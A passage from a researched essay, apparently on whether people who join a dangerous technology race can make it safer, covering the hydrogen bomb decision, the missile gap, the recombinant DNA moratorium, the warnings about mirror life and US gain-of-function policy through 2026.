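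The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, signed a majority annex calling for an unconditional commitment never to build what might become "a weapon of genocide." They thought it by no means certain that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade, and doubted that an American programme would deter it from trying. If the Soviets did use a hydrogen bomb, they argued, retaliating with America's large stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective" to using one. They hoped American restraint would set an example.

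Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a minority annex. They called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light." They wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, but would have made American restraint depend on the Soviet answer. They thought the pledge would need no inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test from outside. They also considered the atomic stockpile sufficient for retaliation.

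If the committee was right about retaliation, the United States could safely have lost this race. The weapons physicist Herbert York later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb and still caught up in time, protected meanwhile by its much larger stock of fission bombs. Bundy found the technical argument persuasive, but he thought a president who had renounced the weapon and then faced an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered the heaviest political damage.

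### Seven minutes

Truman asked three officials to recommend whether to develop the hydrogen bomb: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who opposed it. Acheson could not see why Stalin would copy American restraint, and Bundy found that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever offered a solid reason to expect that he would. The three officials met Truman for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" All three nodded, and Truman said that in that case there was no choice.

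Truman had asked whether the Soviet Union *could* build the bomb, a weaker standard than whether it was building one. Nobody presented Fermi and Rabi's proposal to him. The proposal could also work only for a short time, because a test ban could prevent hydrogen bombs only if it came before the first test. Vannevar Bush made this point to Acheson in 1952, when the programme was too far along to stop.

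In the spring of 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked. Radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate unit of fusion fuel, which then ignites. The main tests followed quickly.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield in megatons | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 | Experimental two-stage device |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Layer Cake | 0.4 | Deliverable single-stage bomb |
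| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 | Deliverable two-stage bomb |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 | Two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft |

The Layer Cake alternated fusion fuel with fissile material, and its yield, unlike a two-stage bomb's, could not be increased indefinitely. American designers had less control over their own weapon than they thought. They expected about six megatons from the Bravo test, according to a caption in the 2025 republication of Hans Bethe's *1950*, but the test yielded 15.

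### Why Bethe joined

Hans Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. After Truman's announcement, he wrote in *Scientific American* that a war fought with hydrogen bombs would destroy the liberties and values it was meant to defend. A few months later he began working on the hydrogen bomb.

At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, Bethe said that his "main motive" for working on the hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1950 had been the hope of proving it impossible (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). A conclusive proof would have applied to the Soviet Union as well, and would have made both countries safer than any treaty could.

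This was an unusual reason for entering a race, and the advisory committee had already pointed out that theory could not settle whether a hydrogen bomb would work. A proof would also have covered only the designs that somebody had thought of. In 1950, calculations by Ulam, Fermi and others did show that Teller's original design had serious problems. *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (Bethe, 1982), an essay Bethe made public 28 years after writing it, suggests that Teller's despair at this result led him to the idea that worked. If so, exposing the flaws in the old design helped to produce a better one.

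Bethe's reason for working on the bomb changed once it looked feasible. He told the hearing that he then felt the United States should have it "first and as soon as possible." He spent more than a year at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1953, leading the theoretical work. In the essay he still called the weapon's development a calamity and thought the country should first have explored an agreement with the Soviet Union. But he wrote that anyone already in a race "clearly must endeavor to win it."

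*In Memoriam* (Garwin and von Hippel, 2005) quotes a third reason he gave later. If he had refused, somebody else would have done the work, and by being around Los Alamos he "might still be a force for disarmament." He added that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist. The hope of influence is not among the reasons in his 1954 essay, so it may partly reflect hindsight.

Few others refused. In a reply to readers of *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield cites Daniel Ellsberg's belief that his father, a factory designer, was the only person who left the hydrogen bomb programme on principle. Ellsberg's father kept his reason secret.

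### Sakharov and parity

Andrei Sakharov, who devised the Layer Cake, entered the Soviet programme because he was assigned to it, not to make anything safer. He had declined invitations to work on the atomic bomb in 1946 and 1947 because he wanted to stay in fundamental physics with his mentor Igor Tamm, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. In 1948 the government assigned Tamm's group to study the hydrogen bomb, and Sakharov "was no longer given a choice," as he wrote in his memoirs, quoted in sakharov.space's *Cold War. Hydrogen Bomb*.

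Sakharov came to believe in the work. In his memoirs, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he argued that the Soviet Union needed to deter the United States and that the world was safer with more than one nuclear power. Because Bethe wanted the United States to have the bomb first and Sakharov wanted the Soviet Union to have it too, success on either side gave the other man a stronger reason to continue.

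### What influence they had, and why

In 1957 Bethe joined President Eisenhower's new science advisory committee and proposed a study of whether a ban on nuclear tests could be verified. He chaired the resulting panel, which designed the first verification system, and he took part in the 1958 talks with Soviet experts in Geneva. Teller and his colleagues then argued that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. Bethe checked the argument and conceded that it was correct in principle, according to *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005). The 1963 test ban treaty left underground tests legal, and Garwin and Gottfried judge that it did little to slow the arms race.

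Bethe had more success opposing missile defence. In 1968 he and Richard Garwin published an article explaining how cheap decoys could defeat the system the government planned. It became the opposition's main document and helped erode support in Congress before the 1972 treaty limited such defences. Garwin is not a neutral source on his own article's influence, but the decline in congressional support is documented.

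Bethe may not have owed much of this influence to his work on the hydrogen bomb. He already had his reputation from the wartime project, and he had been campaigning for international control since 1945. The missile-defence argument drew more on his years as a government adviser than on his knowledge of bomb design. However, Oppenheimer had even stronger wartime credentials and lost his clearance in 1954, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges against him. He had made enemies over other matters too, but refusing to cooperate was clearly risky for anyone who wanted to keep advising the government.

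Sakharov depended much more on having built the weapon. After the 1953 test the government gave him the first of three Hero of Socialist Labour medals, and Holloway thinks such honours later gave Sakharov some protection. He used his position to campaign for a pause in testing and for the 1963 treaty. Meanwhile he helped design the most powerful bomb ever exploded, a 50-megaton device tested in October 1961. The government removed him from secret work after his essay on peaceful coexistence appeared abroad in 1968, and banished him to the city of Gorky from 1980 to 1986. By then he was using his fame mainly to defend human rights, for which he had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975.

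Bethe and Sakharov gained a hearing on test bans after hydrogen bombs existed. The ban they worked for could only limit how countries improved the bombs, while a ban like the one Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949 might have prevented them.

### Would the Soviet Union have waited?

In 1982 Bundy knew of no evidence that Soviet leaders had hesitated over the hydrogen bomb, but some has since emerged from Soviet records. German Goncharov, who helped design the 1955 Soviet bomb, drew on these records in *The Race Accelerates* (1996). Soviet physicists first took up the subject in 1945 because of intelligence about American research. In 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs sent Moscow details of Teller's design, and the government ordered a feasibility study but not the bomb's development. By mid-1949 the physicists had recommended a larger effort, but the leadership did not decide until after Truman's announcement.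 A committee met within four days of it, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered the bomb's development.

Holloway gives the same chronology. He says "nothing happens until February 1950," when Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet nuclear project, told Stalin that the weapon would be difficult and expensive but that the country needed it because the Americans would have it.

Soviet designers also learned from American tests what was possible. Early in 1954 they had a rough plan for a two-stage bomb but seriously doubted that it would work. Goncharov writes that the Bravo test convinced them that an effective design existed. By April they had worked out how to compress the fuel with radiation. They had learned much less from the Mike test, since they did not know its yield and were not even sure that it had been a hydrogen bomb.

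Some evidence also suggests that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead anyway. Beria may have ignored the physicists' recommendation in 1949 only because he was preoccupied with the first atomic test, and might have taken it up soon afterwards. Sakharov seems to have conceived the Layer Cake without help from spies. Soviet theorists were looking for a two-stage design before Mike exploded. Garwin and Gottfried add that, judging by Sakharov's memoirs, the Soviet authorities would never have considered an agreement to refrain. That is a strong objection to Fermi and Rabi's plan, but it does not show that the Soviet Union, a poor country, would have funded the weapon as quickly without an American programme to match.

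American restraint would therefore probably have delayed the Soviet hydrogen bomb without preventing it, and the delay would probably have been longest for multi-megaton weapons. Nobody can say whether it would have been one year or ten. The advisory committee's majority had doubted that the Soviets would succeed within a decade. The Soviets succeeded in under four years, but in response to the American programme that the committee had advised against.

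### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The United States did not have a fully successful ICBM test until November 1958. Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap," in which a large Soviet missile force could destroy American bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to retaliate.

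Daniel Ellsberg wrote a school essay against nuclear weapons in 1944. In the summer of 1958, as a young economist, he worked at RAND, a research institute that served mainly the Air Force. There he became convinced that helping to deter a surprise attack was the best way to increase humanity's chance of survival. He worked seventy-hour weeks and declined to join the pension plan because he did not expect to live to collect it. When his former Harvard adviser accused him of selling out for a high salary, he answered that he would gladly do the work unpaid. Ellsberg analysed nuclear strategy rather than building weapons, but he joined for much the same reason as the refugee physicists.

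He recalled secret forecasts of several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), an internal intelligence memorandum, gives the agencies' 1960 predictions for mid-1961. The Central Intelligence Agency expected 150 missiles on launchers, the Army and Navy 50, and the Air Force 200. The Air Force, which had the most to gain from an American missile programme and was also RAND's principal client, gave the highest figure.

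By September 1961 better intelligence had shown that there was no missile gap. Ellsberg later wrote that the Soviets had "exactly four" ICBMs, against about forty American Atlas and Titan missiles. Belfield traces the figure of four to an intelligence estimate of June 1961, but the sharp reduction came in the September revision, published as the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The published text, from which censors removed some lines, never gives the number four. It puts Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers and allows that, at the low end, the Soviets might be able to fire only a token salvo from "a few launchers." The Air Force dissented and estimated about 50.

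Four is thus a possible reading of the low end, but Ellsberg states it with more confidence than the analysts had. If the American total was about forty, as he says, the analysts' range implies a US lead of between 1.6 and 4 to one, instead of his ten to one. Either way, the United States was ahead, and most Soviet capacity to strike it still lay in bombers and submarines.

The estimate gives less support to Ellsberg's conclusion that Soviet leaders had deliberately given up the chance of a first strike, or to Belfield's that they had decided against a build-up. The analysts thought Moscow had chosen in about 1958 to deploy only a few of its cumbersome early missiles while it hurried to develop a better one. They still believed it wanted several hundred launchers, and expected it to have 75 to 125 by mid-1963. The Soviet Union also had some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles,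 most within reach of Europe. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the American mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages."

Belfield suggests that the false alarm brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by about five years. That seems too long for the invention of the ICBM, because the Soviet Union already had one and the United States had tried to launch one in June 1957, months before the panic began. Five years is more plausible for the growth of the American force. Belfield also notes that the United States did not slow its missile programme after learning that there was no gap. Officials who wanted to continue could cite the same estimate that had shown this, because it also forecast a significant rise in Soviet numbers starting late in 1962.

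## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: leading researchers who stopped

In 1974 the leading researchers on recombinant DNA asked their whole field, themselves included, to put off certain experiments. In 2024 a group that included scientists who had hoped to build mirror-image bacteria asked that nobody make them. Both groups mainly had to persuade fellow biologists and the agencies that funded their research, whereas the physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had to persuade a government that wanted it. Neither group of biologists had entered its field to make it safer, but these cases are the best evidence that people at the frontier can set norms for everyone else, which is much of what safety-motivated entrants hope to do.

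### One experiment called off

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have assembled from the genes of different organisms. They cut DNA molecules with restriction enzymes, proteins that bacteria use to destroy foreign DNA, then join the pieces and put the result into a host, often a bacterium, which copies the new genes whenever it divides. Drug companies now make human insulin this way. In the early 1970s nobody knew whether the method could turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one.

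Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells in a laboratory dish cancerous. He suggested that a graduate student, Janet Mertz, test whether the virus's genes would work inside *Escherichia coli*, a standard laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a young researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned Berg and urged him not to do the experiment. The Center for Genetics and Society quotes Pollack's fear of "a real disaster" if a virus used in laboratories turned out to cause cancer in people. Berg lectured on his work in Sicily that summer, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes him recalling about eighty people drinking beer until midnight while they argued about the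 hazards. He called off the experiment in early 1972.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives a slightly different account, in which Berg had never planned to deliberately put the DNA into bacteria and held off because he could not say for certain that he and his staff were safe.

Either way, Berg's decision did not hold the field back for long. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen at Stanford, Herbert Boyer in San Francisco and their colleagues had copied frog genes and antibiotic-resistance genes in *E. coli*. Recombinant DNA was "coming anyway" in the stronger sense, since other capable people were little more than a year away. By stopping alone, Berg prevented one experiment, but he needed his competitors to agree before he could hold back a whole class of them.

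### The moratorium

At a conference in June 1973, Boyer described an enzyme that made joining DNA much easier, and somebody in the audience remarked, "Well, now we can put together any DNAs we want to." The organisers set aside half an hour the next morning to discuss the hazards. That discussion led to a letter to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg for advice. He gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. Some members were ready to urge a broad moratorium, while others thought that even suggesting one would infringe on a scientist's right to choose experiments. The closest precedent was the physicists' agreement in 1940 to stop publishing on fission, which had restricted publication but not laboratory work.

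The group published its letter in July. It asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link genes from animal viruses to the DNA that bacteria copy. The letter said a third and much larger category, joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, should "not be undertaken lightly," as quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Berg later told the DNA Learning Center, in *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, that the letter singled out certain types of experiment because not every conceivable one was dangerous. Boyer and Cohen also signed, although their own results had prompted the concern.

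The National Library of Medicine describes this as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that scientists observed it universally. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim can only mean that no violation came to light. Scientists also had reasons besides conscience to comply. In Britain, the Medical Research Council, which paid for much of the relevant work, effectively banned the same experiments. The British public was already nervous because smallpox virus had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people. One American company supplied its restriction enzymes on the understanding, printed in an enclosed notice, that customers would not use them for the experiments in the letter.

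### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In February 1975, 153 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the moratorium. They included 133 molecular biologists, 50 of them from outside the United States, along with 16 journalists and four lawyers. Some scientists were reluctant to call any experiment hazardous, in case the moratorium became a permanent ban. Others feared that governments would impose a ban if scientists seemed careless. Berg recalled that the debate turned when somebody proposed ranking experiments by risk and requiring stricter precautions for the riskier ones. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, suggested breeding bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A law professor explained that scientists could be liable for any harm they caused.

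The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. It also recommended deferring a few experiments that no existing laboratory could contain, such as those with genes from highly dangerous microbes.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then had to turn the Asilomar recommendations into usable rules. Many considered its committee's first draft weaker than the recommendations. Berg objected, 48 biologists signed a protest, and the committee tightened the draft. The guidelines, published in the summer of 1976, set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and compulsory showers. They also set three levels of biological containment,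 the second of which required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the lab.

NIH had no legal power to regulate anybody, and its guidelines bound only its own staff and the holders of its grants and contracts. But it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw the money. The Food and Drug Administration later extended the guidelines to industry by announcing that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had complied. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but none passed, partly because scientists lobbied to keep oversight with NIH.

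According to Peterson, experiments resumed in mid-1976, about two years after the letter. The rules began to loosen soon afterwards. At workshops in 1977 and 1978, scientists reviewed the evidence and generally concluded that the feared new diseases would not appear. Researchers had also bred the weakened strains Brenner had asked for, and no recombinant material had escaped. NIH permitted more kinds of experiment and moved others into lower risk categories.

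### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by reminding participants that it would deal with laboratory hazards, not with whether anyone should do this research at all or how to keep it out of biological weapons. Fear of such weapons was fading because the United States and the Soviet Union had been making progress on a treaty to ban them. Leaving out those questions made agreement easier, but it also means Asilomar offers no evidence about restraining somebody who wants to do harm.

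The organisers also chose who could take part. They invited Jonathan Beckwith, a microbiologist in the radical group Science for the People, but he could not come, and they turned down the younger member he suggested instead because they wanted senior scientists. Luis Campos, a historian of science, called the conference "incredibly messy and human" and said it never discussed who would be affected by the technology (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). He thinks participants began to write guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability. Fear of lawsuits may therefore partly explain the guidelines that admirers credit to scientific responsibility.

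Another complaint is that scientists were regulating themselves, through an agency that wanted the research to succeed. NIH partly addressed this by inviting public comment and eventually giving a third of the seats on its advisory committee to non-scientists. Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further by appointing a review board mostly of ordinary citizens, holding public hearings and adding its own containment requirements.

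The most serious limitation of this case is that the hazard proved small. This does not make the moratorium a mistake, since nobody knew in 1974 how large the hazard was, and finding out delayed the work by only two years. But researchers did not have to hold back for long. If the workshops had shown that some of the work was dangerous, researchers would have had to give it up for decades while its commercial value grew, and we cannot tell from this case whether they would have done so.

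### Mirror life

Mirror life could be much more dangerous. Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Living things use almost exclusively left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror life would be an organism, such as a bacterium, built entirely from these reversed molecules. Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check, might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

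Chemists at Purdue University briefly raised the danger of mirror life in 1992, but few people pursued it. In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest adventurous projects to the US National Science Foundation, and settled on mirror bacteria as a strong candidate. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," said John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who recalled that nobody in the room specialised in immunology or infectious disease. The foundation then funded a team to design and build mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) gives the grant as $4 million, while *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (Asimov Press) gives it as $3 million. Public agencies in China and Europe paid for related work.

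The worry came from outside this group. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's former employer, had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began to fund biosecurity work by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, including work on the risks of mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists with the same hope. By early 2024 a larger group was trying, without success, to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Its members included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant. Glass, who had spent much of the previous 20 years developing synthetic cells, said he "started feeling ill" as he went through the arguments.

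In December 2024, 38 scientists published their conclusions in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. They urged that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to the J. Craig Venter Institute, several of the scientists had previously had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria. The group had briefed the White House, the United Nations and several governments so that the warning would not surprise officials.

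### The response in 2025 and 2026

Many institutions have since taken the same position on mirror life. In February 2025, at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work towards mirror organisms. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, only added mirror biology to a list of research that could be misused.

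The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) repeated the researchers' call and found few foreseeable benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, argued for international guardrails well before anyone can create such life. None of these statements is binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders as a step towards government action. But in February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, said he was disappointed that no major scientific body had yet declared a moratorium even on work aimed directly at mirror life.

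There have also been many conferences in Paris, Manchester, Washington and elsewhere, but they are weaker evidence of independent agreement than their number suggests. The scientists who issued the warning founded a charity, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, with money from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) and others. The fund requested the workshop that the US National Academies held in September 2025 and helped pay for another in October, which drew more than 125 people. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that participants at the October meeting discussed how governance could keep pace with the science but did not debate whether such work should ever occur, a question also omitted at Asilomar. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, notes that public agencies paid for the early research,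 while philanthropies concerned with existential risk have backed much of the effort to raise the alarm.

Some scientists doubt the danger. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said that a mirror bacterium would compete badly and "isn't going to survive well." In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and he expects drug-resistant germs to be a bigger threat. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists a lack of significant evidence among the points speakers made at the September workshop. One speaker thought it premature to identify measures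 for reducing the risk. Nobody can settle the question by building the organism, so Fady's centre is funding safer experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules.

Researchers disagree more sharply over how far short of a mirror organism to stop. Adamala would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that assembles proteins in a cell. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China wants to develop one because it might make useful drugs more efficiently, and he argues that it would be very far from a living thing. Even Ellington suggested at the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote a later warning, told BBC Science Focus that a line "just before the final bad outcome" would leave the world at risk if somebody crossed it even slightly.

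BBC Science Focus wrote in July 2026 that it knew of no group trying to make a mirror organism, and in November Nield (2026) still called such organisms hypothetical in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*. These reports are weak evidence that the warning worked, because experts put a mirror organism ten to thirty years away, so nobody could have made one by now even without the warning. Better evidence is that former advocates have abandoned the goal and some funders have ruled it out.

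### Why the researchers could set norms

In both cases someone else raised the alarm, and leading researchers then persuaded their field to take it seriously. Pollack was a junior scientist when he telephoned Berg, and Esvelt was not trying to build a mirror cell. Colleagues found the warning harder to dismiss when it came from Berg, Boyer and Cohen, or from Adamala and Glass, because these scientists were giving up their own work. This supports the premise that influencing a technology requires being at its frontier. But these scientists gained their influence by stopping, so an organisation that keeps building cannot gain it in the same way.

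The researchers who stopped also had few people to persuade. In 1974 a dozen signatories made up much of the recombinant DNA field's leadership, and one conference could hold most of the rest. Very few laboratories could try to build a mirror cell today, though the UN board warns that progress could lower the cost and let more people try.

The few laboratories working on recombinant DNA relied on the same funders. NIH could enforce its 1976 guidelines without a law because American researchers needed its grants. Mirror biology has no single funder, so if American foundations refused to support it, a Chinese ministry or a private company could still fund the work.

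Restraint also meant giving up little profit. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that recombinant DNA had not yet found a practical application. Commercial hopes already existed, and Boyer co-founded Genentech the following year, but no company yet depended on the experiments that scientists were deferring. Mirror organisms have no market, while mirror molecules may have a large one, and "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life," the 2024 warning, did not call for restricting the molecules. Oehm himself co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins. Researchers agree least about the mirror ribosome, which might be both profitable and dangerous.

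Some critics are suspicious of the 2024 warning because it required little sacrifice. Louis Nemzer, a biophysicist quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, called it "a costless way of appearing tough on biosafety." He said it avoided the harder question of how to regulate the experiments virologists were already doing to make existing viruses more dangerous.

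## Making viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for them

Experiments of the kind Nemzer meant became a public controversy in 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. It did not spread from person to person, but health officials feared that a mutation might allow it to. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US government funded both teams, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

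Their purpose, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, was to find genetic markers of the ability to spread among mammals, which health agencies could then look for in wild viruses. This is one kind of gain-of-function research, a term that in its widest sense covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most such experiments are harmless, and the dispute is about the few that could make a germ capable of causing a pandemic.

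The virologists reasoned much like the physicists who feared a German bomb, except that they were racing against natural evolution instead of another country. Studying a wild virus does not make it evolve faster, so their research could not provoke the threat they were guarding against. But they did create a version of that threat in the laboratory, perhaps years before it would have evolved in the wild, and perhaps in a form that never would have evolved there.

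### Two papers and a voluntary pause

Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." He had sent a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent one to *Nature*.

US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that others could misuse, to review both papers. The board had no power to block them. In December it recommended that the journals leave out details that could help somebody do harm. There was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after submission, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions and changed its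 mind. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing one paper in full and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the other, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025).

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, had announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They extended it, then ended it after a year, saying that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others were close. In announcing the pause, they defended the work as safe and important and said they were allowing time for public discussion. They never conceded that the work might be a mistake. Berg and his colleagues had also expected to resume their experiments after 1974, but unlike the flu researchers, who were responding to other people's warnings, they had raised the alarm about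 their field themselves.

### Government rules, 2013 to 2024

In February 2013, a month after the voluntary pause ended, the US health department issued rules for funding this kind of H5N1 research. A proposal had to meet seven conditions, and officials above the funding agency had to approve it. Epstein considers the first condition the most important: the virus had to be one that could evolve naturally. If it couldn't, the research itself would probably be the only possible source of an outbreak.

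The next change followed a series of accidents in 2014 at NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose laboratories should have been among the safest. Staff shipped live anthrax that they believed was dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. None of these incidents involved making a virus more dangerous, but they made accidents easier to imagine. Critics calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group then urged researchers to stop creating potential pandemic germs until someone had properly assessed the risks. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was safe and essential.

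In October 2014 the White House stopped funding experiments that might make influenza or the SARS or MERS coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a new review process for research likely to produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen, whatever organism the researchers started with. The process exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

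In seven years, the department reviewed only four projects. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of the third, and rejected the fourth. Epstein finds this number hard to reconcile with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Some respondents may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. If these don't explain the gap, most of the relevant research was not being reviewed.

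A revised policy in May 2024 ended the exemptions for surveillance and vaccines but dropped the condition that the pathogen be a credible natural threat, a change Epstein calls difficult to explain. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and prominent critic of the experiments, gave the policy an "A minus" in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but he was disappointed that the government would not publish detailed information about risky projects.

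### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

The 2024 policy never took effect as planned. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to begin, President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* said the agency would accept no new applications for such work. According to a notice the University of Maine sent its researchers, NIH said in June that it would end support for existing projects in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it was an odd main target for a policy designed to prevent pandemics.

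The U.S. government issued the permanent rules in July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They prohibit federal funding for research that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. The outcomes include making a germ more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and reviving an extinct one. They also include creating mirror organisms, so the 2024 warning about mirror life is now backed by a government funding ban. Institutions and scientists who break the rules can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding.

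Research that only "could potentially" produce one of these outcomes may go ahead if a new independent body decides that it falls outside the ban. The ban's reach therefore depends largely on how reviewers distinguish a substantial risk from a possibility. Under a footnote, they should also weigh the benefits of work that leads to vaccines and treatments, so the ban is not absolute. Lipsitch, who wanted stricter controls, told *Science* that the policy could prove anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive," as SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought its purpose was to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

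Scientists are still the first to judge whether their own projects are dangerous, but the new review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that applicants have declared safe, a stronger check than under the old system. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until agencies had issued detailed guidance, due in mid-November, and set up the review body. In August NIH also proposed replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines that followed Asilomar with a policy covering all biohazards, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) took comments until 19 October.

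### What the work did for preparedness

Defenders of the H5N1 experiments say that knowing which genetic changes matter should help health agencies recognise a dangerous wild virus, and that having a transmissible strain could help manufacturers prepare a vaccine in advance. Stacey Schultz-Cherry and other flu researchers claimed more specifically in 2014 that data from gain-of-function studies had helped officials choose which viruses to develop candidate vaccines against. This is plausible, but officials also used other evidence, so it is hard to say how different their choices would have been without the experiments.

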